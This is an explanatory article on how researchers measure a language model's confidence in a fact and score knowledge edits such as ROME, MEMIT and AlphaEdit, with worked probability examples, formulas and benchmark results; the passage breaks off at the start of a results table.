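# Measuring how firmly a language model holds a fact and how edits change it

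## Background: how a model states a fact and how an edit changes it

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Training on large amounts of text leaves many facts in its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The weights don't hold a fact such as "the Louvre is in Paris" as a separate entry that someone could look up, as in a database. Some of what a model learns is wrong or goes out of date, and retraining it from scratch for every correction costs too much. Since around 2020, researchers have worked on knowledge editing, also called model editing, which means changing a trained model so that it gives a different answer about one fact and the same answers about everything else.

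Measurements of how firmly a model held the old fact and of whether an edit has worked both start from the probabilities that the model computes.

### From a prompt to a probability

When a language model is given the prompt "The Louvre is in", software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token, which sum to 1. These might be 0.35 for "Paris", 0.20 for "the", 0.002 for "Rome" and almost 0 for "banana" (these numbers are invented). "The model's answer is Paris" is shorthand for a statement about this distribution.

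A model can give the correct token a fairly low probability even when it states the fact correctly. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) collected 1,000 prompts for which GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, named the correct answer in the text it generated. The correct token had an average probability of 27.0% on those prompts. Some of the remaining 73% may belong to other correct continuations. For example, "The Louvre is in" can be followed by "the centre of Paris", which begins with "the" rather than "Paris". An absolute probability is therefore hard to interpret, and many of the standard measures compare one answer with another.

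Many answers run to several tokens, and for these the chain rule of probability applies. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

P(answer | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about where Watts Humphrey works, with "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" as one candidate answer. Suppose each word is one token and the model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.99. The answer's probability is their product, about 0.18. Researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives −1.61 − 0.11 − 0.01 − 0.01, or about −1.74. This sum is the answer's log-probability.

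Each additional token multiplies the score by a number below 1, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. The factors also differ in how informative they are. Liu and colleagues point out that after "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are very likely whatever the question was. Nearly all the information this score gives about Humphrey therefore comes from its first factor.

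### Teacher forcing and free generation

To compute that product, the evaluator has to feed the model "Massachusetts" before measuring the probability of "Institute", even if the model would have written "Harvard" instead. This method, called teacher forcing, scores each token of a reference answer given the correct earlier tokens. The name comes from training, where the same method lets a network process a whole sequence in one pass. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) traces it to work by Williams and Zipser in 1989.

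In ordinary use, the model continues from its own output instead of being given the correct tokens. It produces one token at a time, and *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) describes the context at each step as the prompt plus everything generated so far. Each token may be the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw from the model's probability distribution.

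The two procedures treat mistakes differently. Suppose the reference answer is again "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model's top first token is "Harvard". Under teacher forcing, the evaluator marks the first token wrong, replaces it with "Massachusetts", and finds that the model gets the other three right, for a score of 75%. In free generation, the model writes "Harvard University" and the whole answer is wrong.

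In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on three models of seven to eight billion weights. On their question set, QAEdit, the average success rate was 95.6% under the customary evaluation, which uses teacher forcing, and 38.9% when the edited models wrote their answers freely. Teacher forcing explains only part of this gap, because the two evaluations also differed in the text around the question, where they cut off the output and how they judged a match. Yang and colleagues name teacher forcing and the cutting of outputs to the length of the target answer as the largest causes.

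Teacher forcing is still useful because it directly measures the probability of a particular answer, even one the model would hardly ever write. It becomes misleading when researchers treat the score as a prediction of what the model will write.

### Fact triples and the aims of an edit

Researchers who study model editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Louvre, located in, Paris). A prompt states the subject and relation and leaves the object open. An edit tries to replace the object the model gave before (the old answer) with a new one. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of editing a small GPT-2 model to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. The new answer is deliberately false, so if the model then completes the prompt with "Rome", the edit is evidently the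 cause. A true answer might have come from the training data.

A triple states a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" requires two separate edits.

Researchers judge an edit by three main criteria. *Efficacy* means that the model now prefers or produces the new answer on the edited prompt, for example by ranking Rome above Paris after "The Louvre is in". *Generalization* means that the same holds for other wordings, such as "To visit the Louvre, tourists travel to the city of". *Specificity*, also called locality, means that other facts stay as they were, so the model still places the Eiffel Tower in Paris. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball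 player, with specificity tested by asking the model what sport Kobe Bryant plays. Researchers also check fluency, because a model that answers "baseball baseball baseball" passes the efficacy test but can no longer write coherent text. A few other facts should change along with the edited one, and researchers call these wanted changes ripple effects. For example, a model that places the Louvre in Rome should also place it in Italy.

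Any one of the aims is easy to reach alone. A model that answers "Rome" to every prompt has perfect efficacy, and an unedited model has perfect specificity. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new statement) came close to the first case. With GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, fine-tuning made the new answer more probable than the old one on 100% of edited prompts and 96.6% of paraphrases. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, where the old answer was still correct, the old answer was more probable in only 10.3% of cases, down from 83.0% before the edit. Papers therefore often report the harmonic mean of the three scores, which drops sharply if any one of them is low.

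### Rewriting one matrix

Some editing methods fine-tune the model, some train a second network to predict the weight changes, and some leave the weights unchanged and attach a separate memory. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on many generated documents that present the new fact as true. Most of the measurements in this literature use locate-then-edit methods, which look for the place where the model computes a fact and change only the weights there.

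The locating step needs a little anatomy. Each layer of the network has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position by itself. Both add their output to a running vector, the hidden state at that position. Meng and colleagues searched for the decisive hidden states with a procedure they call causal tracing:

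1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store every hidden state.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject, which lowers the probability of "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put one stored state back in its place, and see how much of the probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that position across several neighbouring layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and doing the same for attention recovered 1.6. From these results, the researchers proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has read its full name. In "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux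 is", an example from *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the place to edit is therefore "Darrieux".

The editing step treats part of the MLP as a lookup table. An MLP has two weight matrices with a non-linear function between them. The vector that enters the second matrix, W, is called the key, k, and the vector that leaves it is called the value, v, so v = Wk. At the last token of "Louvre", k represents the subject, and v encodes properties of the subject, including the information that leads later layers to "Paris". ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues based on this view, changes W in a single layer so that the same key retrieves a different value.

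First it computes k by running the model on several short random texts that end in the subject and averaging the resulting vectors, so that the key does not depend on one particular context. Then it searches for v by gradient descent with all weights frozen. It looks for a vector that, substituted for the MLP's output at that position, makes "Rome" probable after the prompt. A second term in the objective, a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), keeps the predictions after "Louvre is a" close to what they were, so that the Louvre remains a museum. Last comes the change to the weights:

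W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here v − Wk is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. Multiplying this column by the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ gives a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, and the denominator is an ordinary number. That the new matrix does what it should takes one line to check:

W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀk / (kᵀC⁻¹k) = Wk + (v − Wk) = v

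The fraction equals 1 because C is symmetric, so (C⁻¹k)ᵀk and kᵀC⁻¹k are the same number.

Many other matrices would also send k to v. The edit uses C to choose the one that disturbs existing associations least, measured by total squared error. C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys already in use. No complete list of these keys exists, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 vectors collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. The edit shifts the output for another key k₂ by (v − Wk) multiplied by a fraction that depends on C, (kᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

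A toy case with two dimensions makes this concrete. Let ordinary text use the first direction heavily and the second rarely, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let the edited key be (1, 1). A key that lies wholly in the common direction, (1, 0), receives about 1% of the change. Without C it would receive half. The price is that a key in the rare direction, (0, 1), receives 99% instead of half. The covariance thus shifts the disturbance towards directions that ordinary text seldom uses, and any fact whose key lies there is exposed. (Some later accounts print the update without C, among them Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*. That version treats all directions as equally common.)

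The identity W′k = v is exact, but it covers only one matrix and one averaged vector. In a real prompt, the words before the subject change the key slightly, and the search for v may stop before "Rome" is as probable as intended. The cancellation also requires the same k throughout the formula. Yang and colleagues report that the original ROME code handled its keys inconsistently, and they used a corrected version, R-ROME.

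A larger doubt concerns the word "locate". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between the results of causal localization and those of editing. A successful edit at some layer shows that a change there can steer the answer, but not that the model stored the fact there. This matters less for judging edits, because the formula needs only a layer where the substitution works.

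### Many edits at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact at a time. When Meng and colleagues applied it repeatedly to the same model, it held up for ten edits and had begun to degrade at 32. Their successor method, MEMIT, inserts thousands of facts in one batch. With the new keys as columns of a matrix K₁, the wanted values as columns of V₁, and R = V₁ − WK₁ for the gaps, the change to a layer's matrix is

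Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with C₀ = λ · E[kkᵀ]

E[kkᵀ] is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, which is the same statistic as ROME's C up to scale. The coefficient λ sets how much weight preserving old associations gets relative to storing new ones. In ROME, the scale of C cancels between numerator and denominator, and the edit stores the new fact completely, however much this disturbs old associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that both methods aim to preserve old associations and memorize new ones, but ROME imposes the new fact as an equality, while MEMIT only minimizes a squared error.

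Under MEMIT's softer condition, the update for a single fact points in the same direction as ROME's but moves the value only a fraction s/(1 + s) of the way to its target, where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. If s is 4, the edit covers 80% of the distance. If λ is then made ten times larger, s falls to 0.4 and the edit covers 29%. Meng and colleagues found that raising λ improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalization. The overall score was best near λ = 10,000, and they used 15,000 for GPT-J.

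MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the hidden state that layer 8 should output, then edits the layers in order. The edit to layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between the current and target hidden states. MEMIT then recomputes the activations and edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remaining difference, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each layer supplies a roughly equal share, so no single matrix has to change very much.

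AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's weighing of old against new with a prohibition. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and look for directions that these keys do not use. They decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into eigenvectors, keep those whose eigenvalues are close to zero, and build from them a projection matrix P. Any update multiplied by P has no effect on the preserved keys:

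(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The method then solves for the best update of this restricted form, adding a term that protects the keys of earlier edits. The formula for the solution is MEMIT's with P inserted and the preservation term K₀K₀ᵀ removed, which is why the paper presents the method as one additional line of code.

The guarantee is approximate because eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero. Fang and colleagues treat those up to 0.01 as zero, so the edit slightly changes the outputs for the preserved keys. The guarantee covers the keys in the sample and extends to other facts only to the extent that their keys lie in the same directions. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the experiments on the same three models and obtained nearly the same efficacy, generalization and specificity. Performance held for up to 3,000 successive edits and deteriorated after about 5,000.

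ROME and MEMIT date from 2022, but current work still builds on them. Of the ten editing methods that Liu and colleagues compared in 2026, eight are MEMIT or other locate-then-edit methods. The models in these studies are mostly small and open, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3-8B. Editing requires access to the weights, and Liu and colleagues add that the newest models may already have seen the test data in training. It is still unclear how far the results apply to the largest current models.

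### CounterFact and zsRE

Most of the numbers in this literature come from two datasets. Meng and colleagues built one of them, CounterFact, to go with ROME. It contains 21,919 records, each specifying an edit to a false statement. One record changes the American football player Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. Besides the prompt for the edit, a record holds two paraphrases, prompts for longer text about the subject, and neighbourhood prompts about other subjects for whom the old answer is true (here, other linebackers). Meng and colleagues chose false statements partly because earlier benchmarks often used changes to which the model already assigned a high probability, which made editing look easier than it is. Even so, the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the false answer the higher probability in 22.2% of cases, so its efficacy score on CounterFact was above zero before any edit.

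The other dataset, zsRE, is older and was originally intended for training systems that extract facts from sentences. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) rewrote each relation as a set of questions. For example, "educated at" became "Where did x graduate from?" and "What is x's alma mater?". With 1,192 question templates for 120 relations, they generated more than 30 million examples. Editing researchers use a small part of this dataset as a question-answering test. The version used by Meng and colleagues has 10,000 records, each with a factual statement to insert, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact that should stay the same. The new answers are correct, so there is no false answer to compare them with, and the usual score measures whether the model ranks the right token first.

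The unrelated fact was a weak test of damage. Across seven editors on GPT-2 XL, accuracy on it ranged only from 23.2% to 24.9%, and the unedited model scored 24.2%. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of fact, since an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test those subjects, and the editors' scores differ much more on them. The correct answer was more probable than the edit's new answer on 40.4% of the prompts after plain fine-tuning and 75.4% after ROME, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model.

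## Measuring confidence in a fact before any edit

Researchers can judge an edit only by comparing the model before and after it. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already gave some of CounterFact's false answers a higher probability than the true ones, so for those facts there was little to change. Researchers can measure how strongly an unedited model favours an answer in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same fact.

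### What each measure assumes

In the previous section's invented example, a model continues "The Louvre is in" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.35, "the" at 0.20 and "Rome" at 0.002. The most direct measure of confidence is the probability of the correct answer, 0.35, or its logarithm, −1.05. Using this measure assumes that the model can give the answer in only one way, but it could also write "the centre of Paris", which starts with "the".

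"Paris" has rank 1. Rank can be used without interpreting the probability of 0.35, but the top answer has rank 1 whether its probability is 0.35 or 0.99. Rank also depends on which other answers are on the list.

The likelihood margin of Paris over Rome is log(0.35/0.002), about 5.2, which makes Paris 175 times as probable. The margin over "the", the second most probable token in the vocabulary, is only 0.56, but "the" is not a competing answer to the question. The usefulness of the margin therefore depends on which rival is chosen. The margin is unaffected by anything that lowers the probability of both answers by the same factor, such as a prompt with many other plausible continuations.

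Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out the whole distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Its calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that is certain of a falsehood has the same entropy as one that is certain of the truth. Entropy also treats different strings as different answers. A model split evenly between "USA" and "United States" has the same entropy, 0.69, as one split evenly between "Paris" and "Rome".

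The last measure is agreement, either between repeated samples or between paraphrases of the prompt. Sampling at temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the share of samples that name Paris estimates the total probability of all the wordings of that answer the grader accepts. Paraphrasing the prompt instead tests whether the answer stays the same when the wording changes, assuming the paraphrases mean the same thing.

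### Rank in the first tests of factual knowledge

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which introduced LAMA, a test made of facts rewritten as sentences with a blank. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation, such as "[subject] was born in [blank]", and recorded where the correct word ranked among about 21,000 candidate tokens. The strongest model they tested was BERT-large, a masked language model, which fills a blank using the words on both sides of it instead of continuing a text.

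On 34,039 Wikidata facts covering 41 relations, BERT-large ranked the correct word first in 32.3% of cases, in the top ten in about 60%, and in the top hundred in about 80%. The number of facts the model "knows" therefore depends heavily on the rank chosen as the cut-off.

Probabilities show how close a model's candidate answers are, which ranks alone do not. For "Adolphe Adam died in", BERT-large gave Paris a log-probability of −0.5 and London −3.5, making Paris about 20 times as likely. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it gave Rome and Florence −1.8 each. Florence is correct but ranked second, so precision at rank one counts this near tie as a failure. Across relations, Petroni and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the log-probability of BERT's first choice and its accuracy.

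They treated their scores as a lower bound, because a different template might have drawn out a fact that theirs missed. They also included only single-token answers, since longer answers would have required choosing how to combine the token scores.

### Long answers against short ones

Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9, and a rival has one token with probability 0.3. Summing the token log-probabilities gives the first answer about −1.71 and the rival −1.20, so the total favours the rival. Length normalization divides each total by the number of tokens, which gives the first answer −0.86 and leaves the rival at −1.20, so the average favours the first answer.

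The total log-probability is the right quantity for predicting which string the model will produce. It penalizes length, but averaging over tokens biases the score towards answers with predictable endings. With the token probabilities assumed earlier for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" (0.2, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.99), the average log-probability is −0.43. A one-token "Harvard" with a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, so it ranks below "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" even though the model would write it almost three times as often.

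In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. The model gave "Volvo" a probability of 0.012 and "BMW Group" 0.001. After length normalization, the scores were 0.110 and 0.114, which put the wrong answer ahead.

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) compared totals and averages on 7,731 facts, each with a fixed list of candidate answers. Averaging made the models' confidence match their accuracy more closely, but it also made them pick the right answer considerably less often. The researchers kept the total. Averaging over the full sentence also prevented one model, OPT-1.3B, from ever showing a confidence above 0.5.

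### Several names for one answer

When an answer has several names, a language model splits the answer's probability among them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and illustrated it with a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 assigns a higher probability to "USA" than to "Canada", but when the first option is written as "U.S. of A.", it assigns the higher probability to "Canada", which is a worse answer but a much more common string.

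In a hypothetical example, a model asked where Watts Humphrey worked assigns probabilities of 0.25 to "MIT", 0.18 to "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and 0.30 to "Harvard". "Harvard" is the most probable single string, but the two names for MIT total 0.43. An evaluator who compares only the full name (0.18) with "Harvard" (0.30) would conclude that the model has the fact wrong.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the effect by adding up the probabilities of all synonyms of each listed answer and subtracting the probability of the listed form. In the example this is 0.43 − 0.18 = 0.25, if Harvard has no other name. According to the paper, the competition cannot matter if the probability on strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers. Here the probability outside the list is 0.52 and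 the gap is 0.12, so the condition fails.

In one of LAMA's published examples, BERT-large also splits the correct answer's probability between two spellings. For "Pope Clement VII has the position of", it gave log probabilities of −2.4 to "cardinal", −2.5 to "Pope" and −2.6 to "pope". The answer key lists only "pope", which ranked third, although the two spellings together have a probability of about 0.16, against 0.09 for "cardinal".

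### Answers that are common whatever the question

Some answers are likely regardless of the subject. Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that ignored the subject and ranked words by how often they were the answer for that relation in the test data. It scored 22.0% on the Wikidata facts, about two thirds of BERT-large's score. A high probability for "London" may therefore reflect little more than how often London is the answer for that relation.

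The usual remedy is to compare the answer's probability with its probability after a neutral prompt, one that keeps the type of question and drops the subject:

corrected score = log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | neutral prompt)

Suppose a model assigns London a probability of 0.06 and Leeds 0.03 after a prompt about a particular museum, but assigns London 0.08 and Leeds 0.002 after "The museum is in". Naming the museum made London slightly less likely (a ratio of 0.75) and Leeds 15 times as likely. Leeds therefore has the higher corrected score, even though the ordinary likelihood margin favours London by a factor of two. The margin compares two answers after one prompt, so it doesn't correct for how likely each answer is in general.

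Holtzman and colleagues tested this correction on multiple-choice questions. These are the percentages of correct choices under three scores with the largest GPT-3 model.

| Test | Total log-probability | Average per token | Corrected by neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

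The correction helped on most of their datasets, but no score was best on all of them, and switching scores changed the same model's result by more than 20 points on two of these four tests. The corrected score measures how much the subject raises an answer's probability, while the raw score measures the probability itself, so the model in the museum example would still write "London" twice as often as "Leeds".

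In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) applied a related subtraction to whole statements. They took the log-likelihood of a claim after a text announcing a factual statement and subtracted its log-likelihood after a text announcing a non-factual one. Rare words and awkward phrasing lower both likelihoods, so much of their influence should cancel. The test used 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages and models of up to 14 billion weights. It measured AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. The difference reached 0.69, a clear gain over the 0.63 and 0.60 that the two likelihoods reached separately, but it still misordered almost a third of the pairs.

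### Agreement across paraphrases

LAMA used one template per relation. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, collected 328 templates for 38 relations in a dataset called ParaRel. They compared every pair of templates for each fact and defined a model's consistency as the percentage of pairs for which its top answer was the same. The models chose from a restricted list of possible answers, which made agreement more likely.

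BERT-large gave consistent answers to 61.1% of paraphrase pairs, the highest figure among the models tested. In one inconsistent pair, it answered that the Nissan Livina Geniss "is produced" by Nissan but "is created" by Renault. Consistency varied by relation, from 92% for capitals to 44% for owners.

Consistent answers across different wordings don't prove that a model has learned a fact. BERT-large wrongly gave Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues show. Their baseline, which always gives a relation's most common answer, was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate.

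The same experiment gives three defensible estimates of the share of facts BERT-large knows. The model got 48.1% of the facts right with the original LAMA template. The share rises to 65.7% if a fact counts when at least one template succeeds, and falls to 29.5% if every template must succeed.

### Calibration

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Calibration can only be measured over many answers, not for a single fact, because each answer is either right or wrong.

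The usual error measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where nᵦ is the number of answers in bin b and N the total number. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. In one bin of 100 its average confidence is 0.9 and 70 answers are right, and in the other its average confidence is 0.6 and 55 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.125. A variant, adaptive calibration error, sets the bin boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of answers.

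A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless. On a set that is half true and half false, a model that assigns 0.5 to every statement has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't separate true statements from false ones. When Srey and colleagues turned their contrast into a probability, Hindi had a better ECE than English (0.060 against 0.158) but a much worse AUROC (0.58 against 0.78), because the Hindi scores were mostly bunched near the middle. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The Brier score for Hindi was 0.248, almost the same as the 0.25 that a constant 0.5 would get.

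Kissling and colleagues used calibration to compare several of the measures directly, on 29 models. They turned the log-probabilities of the candidate answers into probabilities that sum to 1 and tried these scores, among others:

- the probability of the top answer
- its margin over the runner-up, here a difference between probabilities instead of logarithms
- the average confidence across five paraphrases, where a paraphrase that yields another answer counts as zero
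- the bare share of paraphrases that yield the answer

If three of five paraphrases give "Afghanistan" with a confidence of 0.8 each, the average across paraphrases is 0.48, counting the other two as zero, and the bare agreement is 0.6. For OPT-6.7B, the adaptive calibration error was 0.154 with the top probability, 0.069 with the margin and 0.024 with the average. For Llama-3.1-8B, the margin did slightly better than the average, with an error of 0.040 against 0.048. The top probability was overconfident throughout. Bare agreement did worse than the average, with a Brier score of 0.191 against 0.110 for OPT-6.7B.

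These figures are for closed lists of answers, and they depend on the length of the list. The small models in particular were much better calibrated with many candidates than with few, and the calibration error levelled off only at around 15 to 20 candidates. A confidence of 0.9 that Balach Marri died in Afghanistan means little unless we know which other countries were on the list. A model that is well calibrated before an edit also may not remain well calibrated after it.

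### Facts that a model holds but does not output

Later work has studied the difference between recalling a fact under some wording and recalling it under every wording. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model has encoded from facts that it knows. The study took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and drew eight answers to each question. A fact counts as encoded if the model usually completes it correctly in at least one of two tasks that supply the preceding text of the article. It counts as known if the model usually answers all four plain questions about it correctly, two asking for the object and two for the subject.

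GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models when the study appeared, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. When allowed to reason first, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

The definitions create part of this gap. A model with a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, would "encode" 99% of the facts and "know" 66%, even if it had no special difficulty with recall. But the failures that Calderon and colleagues found were not random. Rare facts were encoded almost as often as popular ones but recalled far less often, and models that failed reverse questions could still pick the right answer from a list. Some of the facts that the models failed to recall were evidently stored but hard to retrieve.

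Gekhman and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one gets the higher score. The score can be anything computed from the model, so the definition applies to both its outputs and its hidden states. They looked for hidden knowledge, which a model has if a score computed from its hidden states ranks answers better than every score based on output probabilities.

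The study tested three models of seven to nine billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another model grade them, and added the true answer if it was missing. They computed three scores from the outputs: the answer's probability, its length-normalized probability, and P(True), the probability of the token "True" when the model judges a proposed answer. They computed the internal score with a linear classifier trained on the hidden states for other questions.

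The classifier did best for every model and relation, with an average relative advantage of 40% over the best output score (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For the Volvo B58, two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. The plain probability ordered three of them correctly, P(True) five and the classifier all eight. "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset, never appeared in 1,000 samples. In 9% of all questions, as in this one, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never produced it.

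The comparison is a little uneven because the classifier was trained on labelled examples and the output scores were not. But its training questions were separate from the test questions, so the labels are very unlikely to have supplied the answers. A high rank also shows only limited knowledge. The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first with a score of only 0.465, which, if read as a probability, would make the answer more likely wrong than right. Still, the result shows that a near-zero output probability is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact.

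One could also ask a model how probable it thinks a statement is. Gekhman and colleagues tried this and dropped it because it worked poorly, but it may work better in stronger models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from many of its responses and checks how well a single stated probability can replace them. The stated probability retained over 90% of the predictive performance for the best models but was a much poorer summary for weak ones. This test compares the stated probability with the model's other behaviour, so a probability can pass and still be wrong about the world.

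### Whether high probability is firm belief

All these measures record what a model favours when nothing in the prompt misleads it. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights had answered correctly in all 30 samples, and added misleading context. In one example, other speakers agree on the wrong name for a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

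A perfect score in repeated sampling did not predict whether the model would resist the other speakers. The model may still have held these facts but gone along with the others, as people do in the conformity experiments that inspired the test.

Xu and colleagues propose also testing related facts. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to a question by the geometric mean of the shares for about eight related questions, for instance about the same person's career. They compared the top and bottom 35% of questions by this score, all of which the models had answered perfectly beforehand. Under pressure from other speakers, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points in the top group and 28.8 in the bottom group, and three other models showed similar differences. Slightly lower initial probabilities of a correct answer could also explain the larger drops in the bottom group. The initial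 test could miss such differences, because a model that is right 98% of the time answers all 30 samples correctly more often than not.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) explicitly controls for probability and starts from two philosophical views of belief. On the Lockean view, believing something means giving it a probability above some threshold. A stricter view, taken from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, requires the probability to stay above the threshold when one supposes any other proposition that one does not disbelieve. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo more fragile than its belief about Paris.

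Their measure, graded stability, is the share of such suppositions under which a belief survives. They estimated it for 12 models with classifiers applied to the hidden states for sentences of the form "Given x, P". The probability of a belief by itself explained 39–47% of the variation in stability, depending on the subject area. Some of the rest must be measurement error, but the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models.

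The researchers then paired beliefs of nearly equal probability and had a simulated user dispute each one three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject area. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. Probability is therefore a partial guide to firmness, and the evidence that stability adds information is consistent in direction but weak. Neither probability nor stability shows that a belief is true. Dies and colleagues point out that an error that withstood all counterevidence would count as highly stable.

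## Scoring an edit by the probabilities of the old and new answers

Each record in CounterFact, the dataset of deliberately false edits, contains an old answer and a new one. The dataset's standard scores compare only the probabilities of these two answers, so they take little compute. But an edited model can assign the new answer a higher probability than the old one and still write something else.

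### The CounterFact scores

The efficacy score is the share of edits after which P(new) is greater than P(old) on the edited prompt. The efficacy magnitude is the average of P(new) − P(old), so it also reflects the size of the difference. The paraphrase score and paraphrase magnitude are the same two quantities on reworded prompts. On neighbourhood prompts, the comparison is reversed because the old answer is still true, so P(old) should be greater.

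The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three shares:

Score = 3 / (1/efficacy + 1/paraphrase + 1/neighbourhood)

Fine-tuning made GPT-J favour the new answer almost everywhere. The ordinary average of its three shares is 69.0, but the harmonic mean is 25.5.

The table shows Meng and colleagues' original 2022 results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, with scores in per cent and magnitudes in percentage points. Constrained fine-tuning limits how much any weight can change, and MEND trains small extra networks that turn an ordinary training step into an edit.

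| Method | Efficacy score | Efficacy magnitude | Paraphrase score | Paraphrase magnitude | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | −4.8 | 24.7 | −5.0 | 30.5 |
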